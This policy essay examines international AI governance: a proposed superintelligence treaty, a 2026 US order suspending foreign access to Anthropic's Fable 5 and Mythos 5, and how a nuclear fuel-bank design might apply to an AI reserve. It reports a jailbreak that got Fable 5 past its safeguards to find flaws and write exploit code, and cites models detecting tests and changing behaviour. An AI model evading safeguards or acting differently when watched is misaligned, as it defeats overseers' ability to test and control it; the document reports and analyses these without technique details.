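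The treaty to halt superintelligence faces a similar complaint, since governments could abuse their powers to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that without a halt, perhaps one to ten people at a private company could end up controlling a superintelligence. Their reply depends on superintelligence coming soon and its makers being able to control it. Someone who doubts that it is coming soon would see the new surveillance but not the danger it is meant to prevent.

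A more practical worry is that each additional member brings more staff who could leak secrets. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen. Belfield would keep the cluster under American guard and rely on the security practices of countries that already share intelligence. He warns that researchers might have to get security clearances, ask permission to travel, and work in windowless offices without their phones, and that many would rather work elsewhere. Under MacAskill's proposal to divide the weights, a thief who stole one founder's part could not use the model, but an employee could still remember how the project trained it, which could be enough for a rival with its own chips.

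International projects are also slow. Seifert, in *All sounds good except when you look*, counts almost four and a half years from the 1949 speech that proposed CERN to the last founder's ratification. If the cost of a leading training run keeps growing by a factor of 2.4 each year, as the blueprint assumes, it would grow about fiftyfold in that time, and a budget agreed at the start would be far too small by the end.

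The usual remedy for delay is to begin with fewer countries. MacAskill would have a small group negotiate first and invite others later. Belfield would start with a pilot project and order the next generation of chips in advance, instead of competing for those already on sale. Both ideas would save time but leave most of the world with no part in writing the rules.

### Why the leaders would join

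The United States already has most of the computing power, so it has the least obvious reason to share control. MacAskill and Belfield both point out that it still needs its allies. Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies are essential to making advanced chips, and the allies could also contribute money, electricity and researchers. Under Forethought's proposal, the United States would get priority access to scarce chips and would still control most decisions.

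The allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines from the United States, sell them to China, close their markets to American AI or forbid their citizens to work on American projects. These threats are not very credible today. Belfield notes that the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence, and he doubts that Britain or France could take its place. MacAskill agrees that many of the demands seem far-fetched. He thinks governments would behave differently if they believed that superintelligence was close and that whoever built it first might disempower everyone else. But he thinks it more likely that American leaders will see AI as important in the way electricity was, in which case he expects them to care mostly about sharing the cost.

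It is harder to see why China would cooperate. Belfield would exclude China, and accepts that it might feel threatened and respond with espionage, cyberattacks or worse. He hopes that a project with many members would reassure China, because they could hardly plan a surprise attack in secret. MacAskill would invite China to join, and the United States could not exclude it with 52% of the votes, because excluding a willing member would take two-thirds. But the United States could make most decisions alone, and could block a vote to grant China good standing if China stayed out. If China expects to catch up, it has little reason to stop training its own models on those terms.

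The proposed treaty to halt superintelligence would give China a leading role equal to that of the United States, which would give up its lead in AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept it. Their proposal depends on leaders changing their minds once they understand the danger. In September 2026, neither country's leader signed the Norwegian and Finnish appeal, which asked for far less.

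## The 2026 suspension of an American AI model and the question of assured access

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to stop foreigners using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days later. Countries that had worried about depending on American AI now had an actual case of lost access to debate.

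### Who lost access

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. It gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, who used it to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Fable 5 was for general use and passed questions about cybersecurity to an older model.

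The order arrived three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. It covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that day. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

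| Users | Lost access | Regained access |
|---|---|---|
| The public everywhere (Fable 5) | 12 June | 1 July |
| Approved American institutions (Mythos 5) | 12 June | After the exemption of 26 June |
| Foreign Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) | 12 June | After 30 June; Anthropic announced no separate date |
| Users of Anthropic's older models | Unaffected | Unaffected |

About 150 organisations in more than 15 countries had Mythos 5 before the order, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms had access to Mythos. The larger figure probably includes users of Mythos Preview, an earlier version that Anthropic had shared since April. Glasswing members reportedly kept the Preview throughout the suspension (*Resilience in Innovation*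 (2026)), so some foreign defenders may have lost only the newest version.

### A licence for remote use

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs an export licence. He cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the 2018 power (The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)).

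It is doubtful that either provision covers hosted access, because the model weights stayed in the United States and users abroad received only answers. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power to control such use.

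The department could reply that a foreign developer can distill a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether this is enough. The rules do not count it as an export when a company shows a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form of a program, although a skilled person can reconstruct the source code from it. Lawfare, a legal site, called the framework at least "facially plausible". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

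Members of Congress asked whether the Commerce Department had carried out the required public notice and consultation (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). If he is right, the department can cut off worldwide access to a model by private letter, without review by any other agency.

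### The security case

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models. They were alarmed by a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. A senior White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had verified the findings (We Got This Covered). If a jailbreak could release the model's full abilities, anyone with an account would have a hacking tool that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reported that experts worried especially about banks, which rely on interconnected and often decades-old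 systems.

Officials had also begun to doubt that Anthropic knew who it was giving access to. They had approved a list of 111 organisations for early access to the new Mythos. Anthropic then added about 50 more and took several days to name them, the Washington Post reported, according to the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun. One partner was SK Telecom, a South Korean company that officials suspected of links to China. The company denied any links, and Anthropic cut off its access as soon as the White House asked (The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*).

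The administration says it asked Anthropic to pause the release and used export controls only when that failed (Axios, *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). People close to the company dispute this. But if officials believed the danger was serious, they had good reason to act first and investigate afterwards, because a developer can switch a hosted model off in hours and restore it later, while nobody can undo a successful attack on a bank or a power grid. Waiting for a new regulation would have left the jailbreak usable for months.

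The pressure also led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests. In response to the same pressure, the company agreed to report malicious activity to the government and to give officials earlier access to its most powerful models.

The evidence about this particular jailbreak is less convincing. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all eight could write the same demonstration. The company stood to benefit from that result, but it also reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Kessler told Congress that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, and when members asked who had analysed them, he pointed to the same centre.

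The order's reach is also hard to justify, since a rule about military intelligence in a few countries barred Canadians and Germans. Officials could answer that a narrower ban would have been easy to evade, because Anthropic could not verify nationality and a spy could lie about it.

More than 100 security experts asked the government to lift the order, arguing that it could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them (Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic* (2026)). If weaker models can find the same flaws, attackers lose little when the best model goes offline, while defenders lose their best tool for finding them first. This is the main security argument for assured access, and it applies equally to hospitals and power companies outside the United States.

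### Europe and the G7

The European Union had spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos. It needed American approval, and Washington had at first opposed sharing the model with any foreign government, according to Digi24's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*. The EU's cybersecurity agency got access at the start of June. The EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

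The European Commission responded that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" (Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*). Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, said that Europe was not a security risk and that the episode showed why the continent needed to depend less on foreign technology (Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026)). She also raised the ban directly with the Trump administration.

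Leaders of the G7 countries met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let chosen countries or companies use advanced American models, but they did not reach an agreement. President Macron told reporters it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers, but called the order "strictly nationalist" (Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026)). He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if it could be cut off at any moment (Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, shared the concern and wanted democracies to have unrestricted access to protect critical infrastructure.

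### Britain's testers

A second dispute concerned testing. Britain's AI Security Institute examines frontier models for dangerous abilities, often before release, and had helped test Fable 5's safeguards. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute early access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Politico then reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give the institute the models they launched on 22 September until American officials had tested them.

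It is unclear whether the US government also prompted the first refusal. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the refusal to the American request, but Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

A senior American official defended the policy by saying that the companies were American and that the same rule applied to every new frontier model. Testing at home first makes some sense, because each extra organisation that holds an unreleased model adds to the risk of a leak. But the institute looks for the same dangers as the American testers, so excluding it also makes a flaw more likely to reach the public.

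On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had lifted the block (The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan had lobbied for the change but would not promise that it would last. He said a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

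### The comparison with 1974

When the United States stopped signing enrichment contracts in June 1974, foreign customers learned that its promise of equal access could give way to domestic priorities. AI users learned much the same in 2026. In both cases the US government then chose whom to serve, favouring a few countries that had presidential promises in 1974 and American institutions in 2026. But the customers in 1974 lost no deliveries and had years to find another supplier, such as Urenco or Eurodif, whose enriched uranium worked just as well. The users in 2026 lost a working service in one evening and had no stockpile. They could switch to older models the same day, though none of these matched Mythos 5 at finding software flaws. The causes also differed. The 1974 problem was a shortage of capacity, which new plants in Europe eventually solved. The 2026 suspension came from the government's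 fear of misuse, which more data centres would not have eased, since Anthropic already had the capacity to keep serving all its users.

### Proposed remedies

Many governments' first response was to build more themselves. The European Commission was already planning large computing centres and laws to strengthen European cloud, chip and AI companies, Macron promised more money for French AI, and Narayan argued that Britain should develop more of its own technology. Critics say Europe is years behind. A home-built model that trails the best American one would keep offices and factories running through a cut-off, but it would be less useful against an attacker with a better model.

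Using several suppliers is quicker. Virkkunen wants Europe to rely less on single companies and on other countries (PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026)). Relying less on other countries matters more. On the day Lutnick exempted the American institutions, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved, so a customer with contracts at both companies would still have been without either firm's newest model. The heads of Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada warned at the time of the G7 summit about relying on American suppliers, though both companies sell competing products.

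Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give the firmest protection against a cut-off. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that nobody can practically contain such a model after its release. A country that has the weights and enough chips can therefore ignore an export order. Chatham House observes that some countries already prefer China's open models. But if researchers found a dangerous jailbreak in an open model, its developer could not withdraw it or make users install a fix, so open weights also do the most to undermine the security case for a cut-off.

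A contractual guarantee would have to come from the American government, because the order threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties and the company could not have kept a promise of uninterrupted service. Britain's Nuclear Fuel Assurance deals with this problem by limiting when a supplier government may revoke an export licence. In his June exemption, Lutnick instead reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). The United States could promise to treat vetted defenders in allied countries like American ones, though it could hardly promise never to withdraw a dangerous model. Equal treatment would have put some allied defenders on the list of 26 June.

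Clearer American law would help foreign customers too, though they would have no vote on it. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in statute. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, took a similar view and warned against "impulse and political favoritism" (MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*). Kessler expects more rules on model releases, but told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

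The proposals for a multilateral body mostly concern standards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the G7 for an international forum to set common tests and analyse risks. Chatham House suggested that middle powers build on the UN's talks to cooperate among themselves, and the September leaders' call included mandatory testing. Shared standards could settle some disputes before they lead to a ban, but none of these proposals would oblige Washington to keep a model available. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have started drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft rates a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to find. If Anthropic's tests were sound, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion. But the scale is voluntary,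 and the Commerce Department could ignore it.

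## How a fuel bank's design would carry over to AI

Countries that lost access to American models in June 2026 had no equivalent of the IAEA's fuel bank to turn to. Anyone designing a reserve for AI would have to answer the same questions the agency answered for uranium: what to stock, who owns it, who can veto a release, what triggers one, which countries qualify, who pays, and where to keep the stock. What to stock is the hardest question, because AI has no single equivalent of low-enriched uranium.

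### What the reserve would hold

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three ways to share AI's benefits. Governments and companies can share the resources for building AI, such as chips, data and training for engineers. They can share access to finished systems, through subsidies, lower prices or models that anyone may download, or they can share the money that AI earns. A reserve could therefore stock chip time, hosted access or money. It could also hold model weights in custody, which would suit Belfield's plan to transfer weights to a licensed company or agency in each country.

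| Stock | What a country would draw | What happens to it over time | Who could still stop its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Time on the reserve's chips | Better chips appear, but old ones can run newer models | The reserve and the host country |
| Weights in custody | A copy of a model | The model works as before while others overtake it | Almost nobody, if the country runs its own copy |
| Hosted access | Use of a model on its developer's computers | The developer can keep it up to date | The developer and its government |
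| Money | Cash to buy any of these | It buys more of the same ability each year | Any supplier that refuses to sell |

LEU keeps for years, and it is easy to track because inspectors can count the cylinders and reactors use it up. A reserve of AI model weights, by contrast, would still have the original after giving a country a copy, so it could serve ten countries at once and never run out. But the recipient could make copies too, and no inspector could be sure of finding them all. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) compares weights to encryption software, which governments tried and failed to contain with export controls in the 1990s.

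The recipient could also change what the model does. Gomes cites an experiment in which as few as ten training examples, costing under $0.20, could undo a model's safety training. By contrast, a country would need an enrichment plant to turn LEU into bomb material.

It might help to seal the weights, like the centrifuges in Germany's proposed fuel plant. Some processors can run a program inside a protected area that even the computer's owner cannot read. But Gomes reports that most such systems use general-purpose processors. In tests with DeepSeek's models, the chips normally used for AI were on average 12 times faster than these. For now, sealing is practical for small models but not for the best ones.

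Chip time is the most flexible of these stocks, because a country could use it to run a model, adapt one or train its own. Dennis and colleagues suggest that governments could pool chips, as they pool money for CERN, or pay for time on commercial clouds. Belfield's partnership could also supply second-hand chips by selling each generation to the licensed companies and agencies when it moved to the next.

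### Ninety days for a country's hospitals

Suppose a country of 10 million people wants to protect its hospitals, which use AI to summarise records, draft letters and check prescriptions. The calculation below measures this work in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. The inputs are illustrative assumptions.

| Quantity | Assumption or result |
|---|---|
| Patient contacts per day | 60,000 (assumed) |
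| Tokens per contact | 50,000 (assumed) |
| Tokens per day | 3 billion |
| Average load | About 35,000 tokens a second |
| Peak load, at three times the average | About 104,000 tokens a second |
| Capacity of a server with eight H100 chips | 10,000 tokens a second (assumed) |
| Servers, with half as many again as spares | 16 |
| Chips | 128 |

At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, the chips would cost $4 million. If the hospitals used ten times as much AI, perhaps to analyze scans and long records as well, they would need about 1,250 chips, costing $39 million. That is still less than half the price of one reactor reload.

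The number of chips doesn't depend on the 90-day length of the emergency. The same 16 servers could run for a week or a year, and only the bills for electricity and staff would change. A compute reserve provides a rate of work, whereas a fuel bank stores a quantity of fuel. Unused chip time can't be saved for later, so leaving the chips idle between emergencies would be wasteful. The reserve could rent them to researchers on condition that hospitals can take them back at short notice.

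Buying the same service from a developer would also be fairly cheap. According to Dennis and colleagues, reading a million tokens and writing another million with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $18 in January 2025. At that average of $9 per million tokens, the hospitals' 270 billion tokens would have cost $2.4 million.

Getting a suitable model would be harder than paying for the compute. If the hospitals normally use a closed model, only its developer can supply the weights. An open model could replace it, but the hospitals would have to connect it to their software and test it, and a regulator might have to approve it. Ukraine had a similar problem with fuel assemblies, where having enriched uranium was not enough. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes a partial remedy that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already uses, in which makers of AI medical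 devices can agree with the agency in advance on changes they may make later without a new review. A health ministry could similarly approve a back-up model before any cut-off and practise switching to it. It would have to prepare early because a hospital would notice the loss of its model within minutes, whereas a reactor can usually run for months after a missed delivery.

### A stock that loses its value

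By the end of 2024, the spot price of the IAEA's stored uranium was more than five times what the agency had paid, while AI services have been getting cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a reserve that bought $100 million of hosted AI use in advance would be worth about $8 million after one year and $600,000 after two.

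That rate is an average, and Gomes cites earlier Epoch figures showing falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. The cost of running existing models has fallen faster than the cost of training new ones. If Epoch's 13-fold rate has held since January 2025, the hospitals could now buy answers of the same quality for under $20,000.

Chips hold their value better than prepaid services because they can run next year's models. Gomes reports that hardware costs fall by about 30% a year, which accounts for a factor of about 1.4. The remaining factor of nine would have to come from better models, better software and lower profit margins. A stored chip benefits from much of this, so after a year it might do several times as much of the same work. Money benefits from all of it but is no help if every suitable supplier refuses to sell. A reserve would probably do best with a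 modest number of chips, the newest weights it could lawfully hold, and enough money to keep renewing both.

A reserve could cheaply insure services that only have to meet a fixed standard, such as drafting hospital letters. Replacing what the users of Mythos 5 lost in 2026 with a reserve would be difficult, because people defending a computer network need a model that can keep up with their attackers' models, and that standard rises every few months.

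### The power to withdraw

Dennis and colleagues list a provider's ability to grant, adjust or withdraw access as an advantage of cloud computing. A provider that monitors its customers may notice someone preparing a cyberattack and can stop them within hours. The IAEA has no such power over LEU after delivery, so it has to rely on inspectors and the customer's promises.

The supplier's power to cut off access also makes hosted access a poor guarantee. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that has planned around shared AI may be left more vulnerable and dependent than before if the supplier suddenly withdraws it. A hospital that no longer employs people to write up its notes, for example, would then be worse off than one that had never used AI. Giving the country its own copy of the weights would solve this, but nobody could then take back a model that turned out to be dangerous. Gomes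 cites work by the researcher Lennart Heim saying that even allies might avoid chips with a remote off-switch.

The conflict is smaller if the reserve guarantees a level of service instead of a particular model. The American order of June 2026 stopped Anthropic's two newest models, but the company's older models kept running. A supplier could keep the right to withdraw any model, as long as the customer still had another that passed an agreed set of tests. The reserve could also give customers the weights of modest models for everyday use and offer only hosted access to models that are good at hacking. Hospitals would then have a firmer guarantee than network defenders, who would need the hosted models.

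### Ownership and vetoes

The IAEA owns its uranium outright, and its staff refused to let suppliers' consent rights block a delivery. An AI reserve could buy chips too, although it would depend on their maker for repairs and software. Developers would be much less willing to sell their weights. They might license them, but a licence would be of little use if the developer could revoke it or be ordered to by its government. The reserve would need both the developer and the government to agree in advance that it could release the model without asking again. Open-weight models largely avoid this problem because the reserve can download them.

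Cryptography could divide control of the chips among several governments. Belfield describes chips that would start a large training run only after every party had approved it with a digital signature. That might suit a project whose members worry about secret training, but in a reserve it would let any member block a release. Gomes proposes requiring several parties to agree before anyone can slow down the chips or revoke a licence. He also proposes recording every such decision in a log that nobody could secretly alter, and letting the rules expire unless members renewed them.

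In a reserve with nine member governments, any one could block a release if all nine had to approve it. If each cut-off needed six approvals, no government could impose one alone, but six might not agree quickly enough to stop an attack in progress. One solution would be to let any member suspend a model for three days, after which the suspension would end unless five others supported it. The hardware for these controls is still mostly at the research stage, and Gomes expects older chips without it to remain in use for years.

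### What counts as a cut-off

The IAEA's bank requires a country to try other sources first, and the agency must normally give Kazakhstan 90 days' notice of an export. The public lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days. An AI reserve that followed the same procedure would not have provided access before the service came back.

An AI reserve would need a trigger that people could check within hours, such as a government order that stops a country's users from reaching a listed service. The reserve could then start supplying at once and examine the reasons afterwards. Its founders would also have to decide whether to cover less obvious cases, such as a supplier that keeps the service running but withholds the newest version, raises the price tenfold, or excludes certain nationalities. The cause of an outage makes little difference to a hospital, so there is a good case for covering technical failures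 too, as the IAEA's bank does in principle.

If the supplier has withdrawn a model because it is dangerous, the reserve should release a different one, so that the guarantee doesn't undo a justified safety measure.

### Which countries would qualify

A country qualifies for the IAEA's bank only if a safeguards report has found no diversion of its declared nuclear material. Rost points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, while tests of an AI model can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot prove that the model has none. Some models also detect tests, with up to 80% accuracy in one study he cites, and change their behaviour. The reserve could use the provider's records to check how a customer had used hosted models, but if a customer received the weights, it could not verify that the customer had never copied them.

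*Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, a series by Hatz and a co-author, identifies a related difficulty. Eisenhower's bargain offered countries peaceful technology if they accepted limits on weapons, but AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material. The series suggests "if-then commitments", under which developers may continue unless tests reveal a dangerous ability that the parties have defined in advance. A reserve could similarly hold only models that stay below the agreed limits. It would then have less need to judge its customers' intentions, but it would still depend on tests that can miss dangerous abilities.

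Strict conditions could also make the reserve a means of pressure. Dennis and colleagues mention that suppliers might forbid a country from developing competing models or require it to use only their cloud services. Developing countries objected to early fuel-bank proposals because the sponsors wanted them to give up enrichment. An AI reserve that asked its customers to give up building their own models would probably meet the same resistance.

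### Who would pay

The IAEA's donors paid for the first stock of uranium, and a customer must pay to replace what it takes. Model weights are not used up, so an AI reserve could charge only for electricity, staff and chip time. Some countries might still be unable to afford that. Dennis and colleagues calculate that $18 of Claude use in January 2025 equalled about 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. A year's subscription to ChatGPT Plus cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries.

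Companies could charge poorer countries less, as some software firms already do, but people in rich countries might get the lower price by disguising their location. Governments could also subsidise access, perhaps to promote their own companies. The US Export-Import Bank approved nearly $8 million to help foreign buyers pay for American AI between January 2020 and September 2023.

Larger sums might come from AI profits. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, companies would promise now to give away part of any future profits above a very high threshold. Promising early costs companies little in expectation, because none knows whether it will ever earn that much. A public fund could instead buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends, so that its income would grow as AI became more disruptive. Governments could also tax AI profits and spend more on foreign aid, but only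 five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.

*Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026) compares nine international funds, including the vaccine fund Gavi, to find rules that an AI fund could borrow. It recommends that no contributor hold more than 20% of the votes, that donors renew their contributions every three to five years, and that the fund keep enough cash for 12 months of spending. Regular renewal matters more for AI than for uranium, because chips bought with one large gift, like the one that started the IAEA's bank, would soon be outdated. The 20% limit would rule out the 52% share that MacAskill proposes for the United States. The paper calls its rules hypotheses because nobody has tested them on AI.

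In 2025, the UN Secretary-General proposed a voluntary Global Fund for AI and a system for matching in-kind donations. A company could use such a system to donate time on its chips, which might cost it less than giving cash when its data centres had spare capacity. But it would also have to promise time for emergencies, when its paying customers might want it too.

### Where it would sit

Kazakhstan would gain little by seizing the fuel bank's low-enriched uranium, but almost any government could use a seized data centre. The reserve could encrypt its model weights so that the host government got only the chips, but customers would still lose their service.

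The consultants' 1946 remedy of spreading the plants among many countries is much cheaper for AI. A second copy of a model costs almost nothing apart from security, whereas a second stock of uranium as large as the IAEA's would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at recent prices. Running a model in several places can also bring the service closer to its users. Training is less suited to this arrangement. In one experiment Belfield cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across scattered computers.

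There are few places to choose from. Gomes cites a survey that found public cloud centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips used for AI. The United States and China together had 49 of the locations with such chips, and the rest of the world had 52. A reserve outside those two countries is possible, but placing it close to the poorest customers would mean building where there is little existing capacity. Dennis and colleagues note that about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access; these people could not use a distant data centre.

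### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Specialists disagree about whether nuclear history is a useful guide to AI. An essay from the policy centre CIRSD names Sam Altman and the AI researcher Gary Marcus among those who wanted an AI version of the IAEA. Several nuclear experts advised against following the nuclear model closely.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn give three objections in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). First, AI has uses across the economy, while the most important political use of nuclear technology is in weapons. Second, AI has no input as easy to withhold as enriched uranium or plutonium. Third, a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, while the strategic value of AI increases gradually with its quality. They prefer to build on bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as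 the International Civil Aviation Organization.

In a Chatham House article, *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) add that nuclear materials leave traces that inspectors can detect, whereas software is difficult or impossible to contain. They would have regulators approve AI products in stages, as the FDA does with medicines, and create an international panel to gather evidence, as governments did for climate change. They also wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. The evidence on cyberattacks has grown since then. Rost cites British government tests in which models completed tasks that normally require more than ten years of professional experience.

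Belfield disagrees that AI has no input governments can withhold. He writes that each nuclear item on the main suppliers' export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. His argument is strong for new chips but weaker for models, which anyone can copy. Smugglers have also moved chips past the controls. According to Gomes, American prosecutors said in December 2025 that they had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of chips.

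In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich argues that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line lay between peaceful and dangerous nuclear work, a boundary that critics often assume is clear. Governments settled on the controls they could agree to, which were not always the most reliable ones. The lack of a natural boundary in AI is therefore a real difficulty, but not a new one.

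*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, covering early attempts at control, security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It provides terms for describing rivalry between states, draws attention to schemes that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. These are fair reasons to study the history, but they don't support copying any particular institution.

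Law and Ho (2023), in *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance*, consider the lessons for AI governance from the IAEA's double task of promoting and controlling nuclear technology. Countries may accept controls more readily if they also get benefits, but Law and Ho also cite the studies by Fuhrmann and by Brown and Kaplow, which linked peaceful nuclear help to weapons programmes. Hatz includes Law and Ho among the writers who doubt that AI governance should copy any single institution. In an AI reserve, the two tasks could conflict when the same officials wanted to supply a country and had to decide whether it qualified. The independent reviewers whom Velasco and colleagues recommend could make that decision instead.

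Most of the objections are stronger against an AI inspectorate than against a reserve. If AI is useful in proportion to its quality, as Horowitz and Kahn argue, a reserve of slightly outdated models would still be worth having. If models are hard to contain, the reserve could easily obtain good ones, but so could its customers. Dennis and colleagues accept that this may make sharing schemes redundant, since people in most countries can already download models close to the best. A reserve would matter more if a few companies kept the best models to themselves, but those companies and their governments would then have the most to lose by contributing them.
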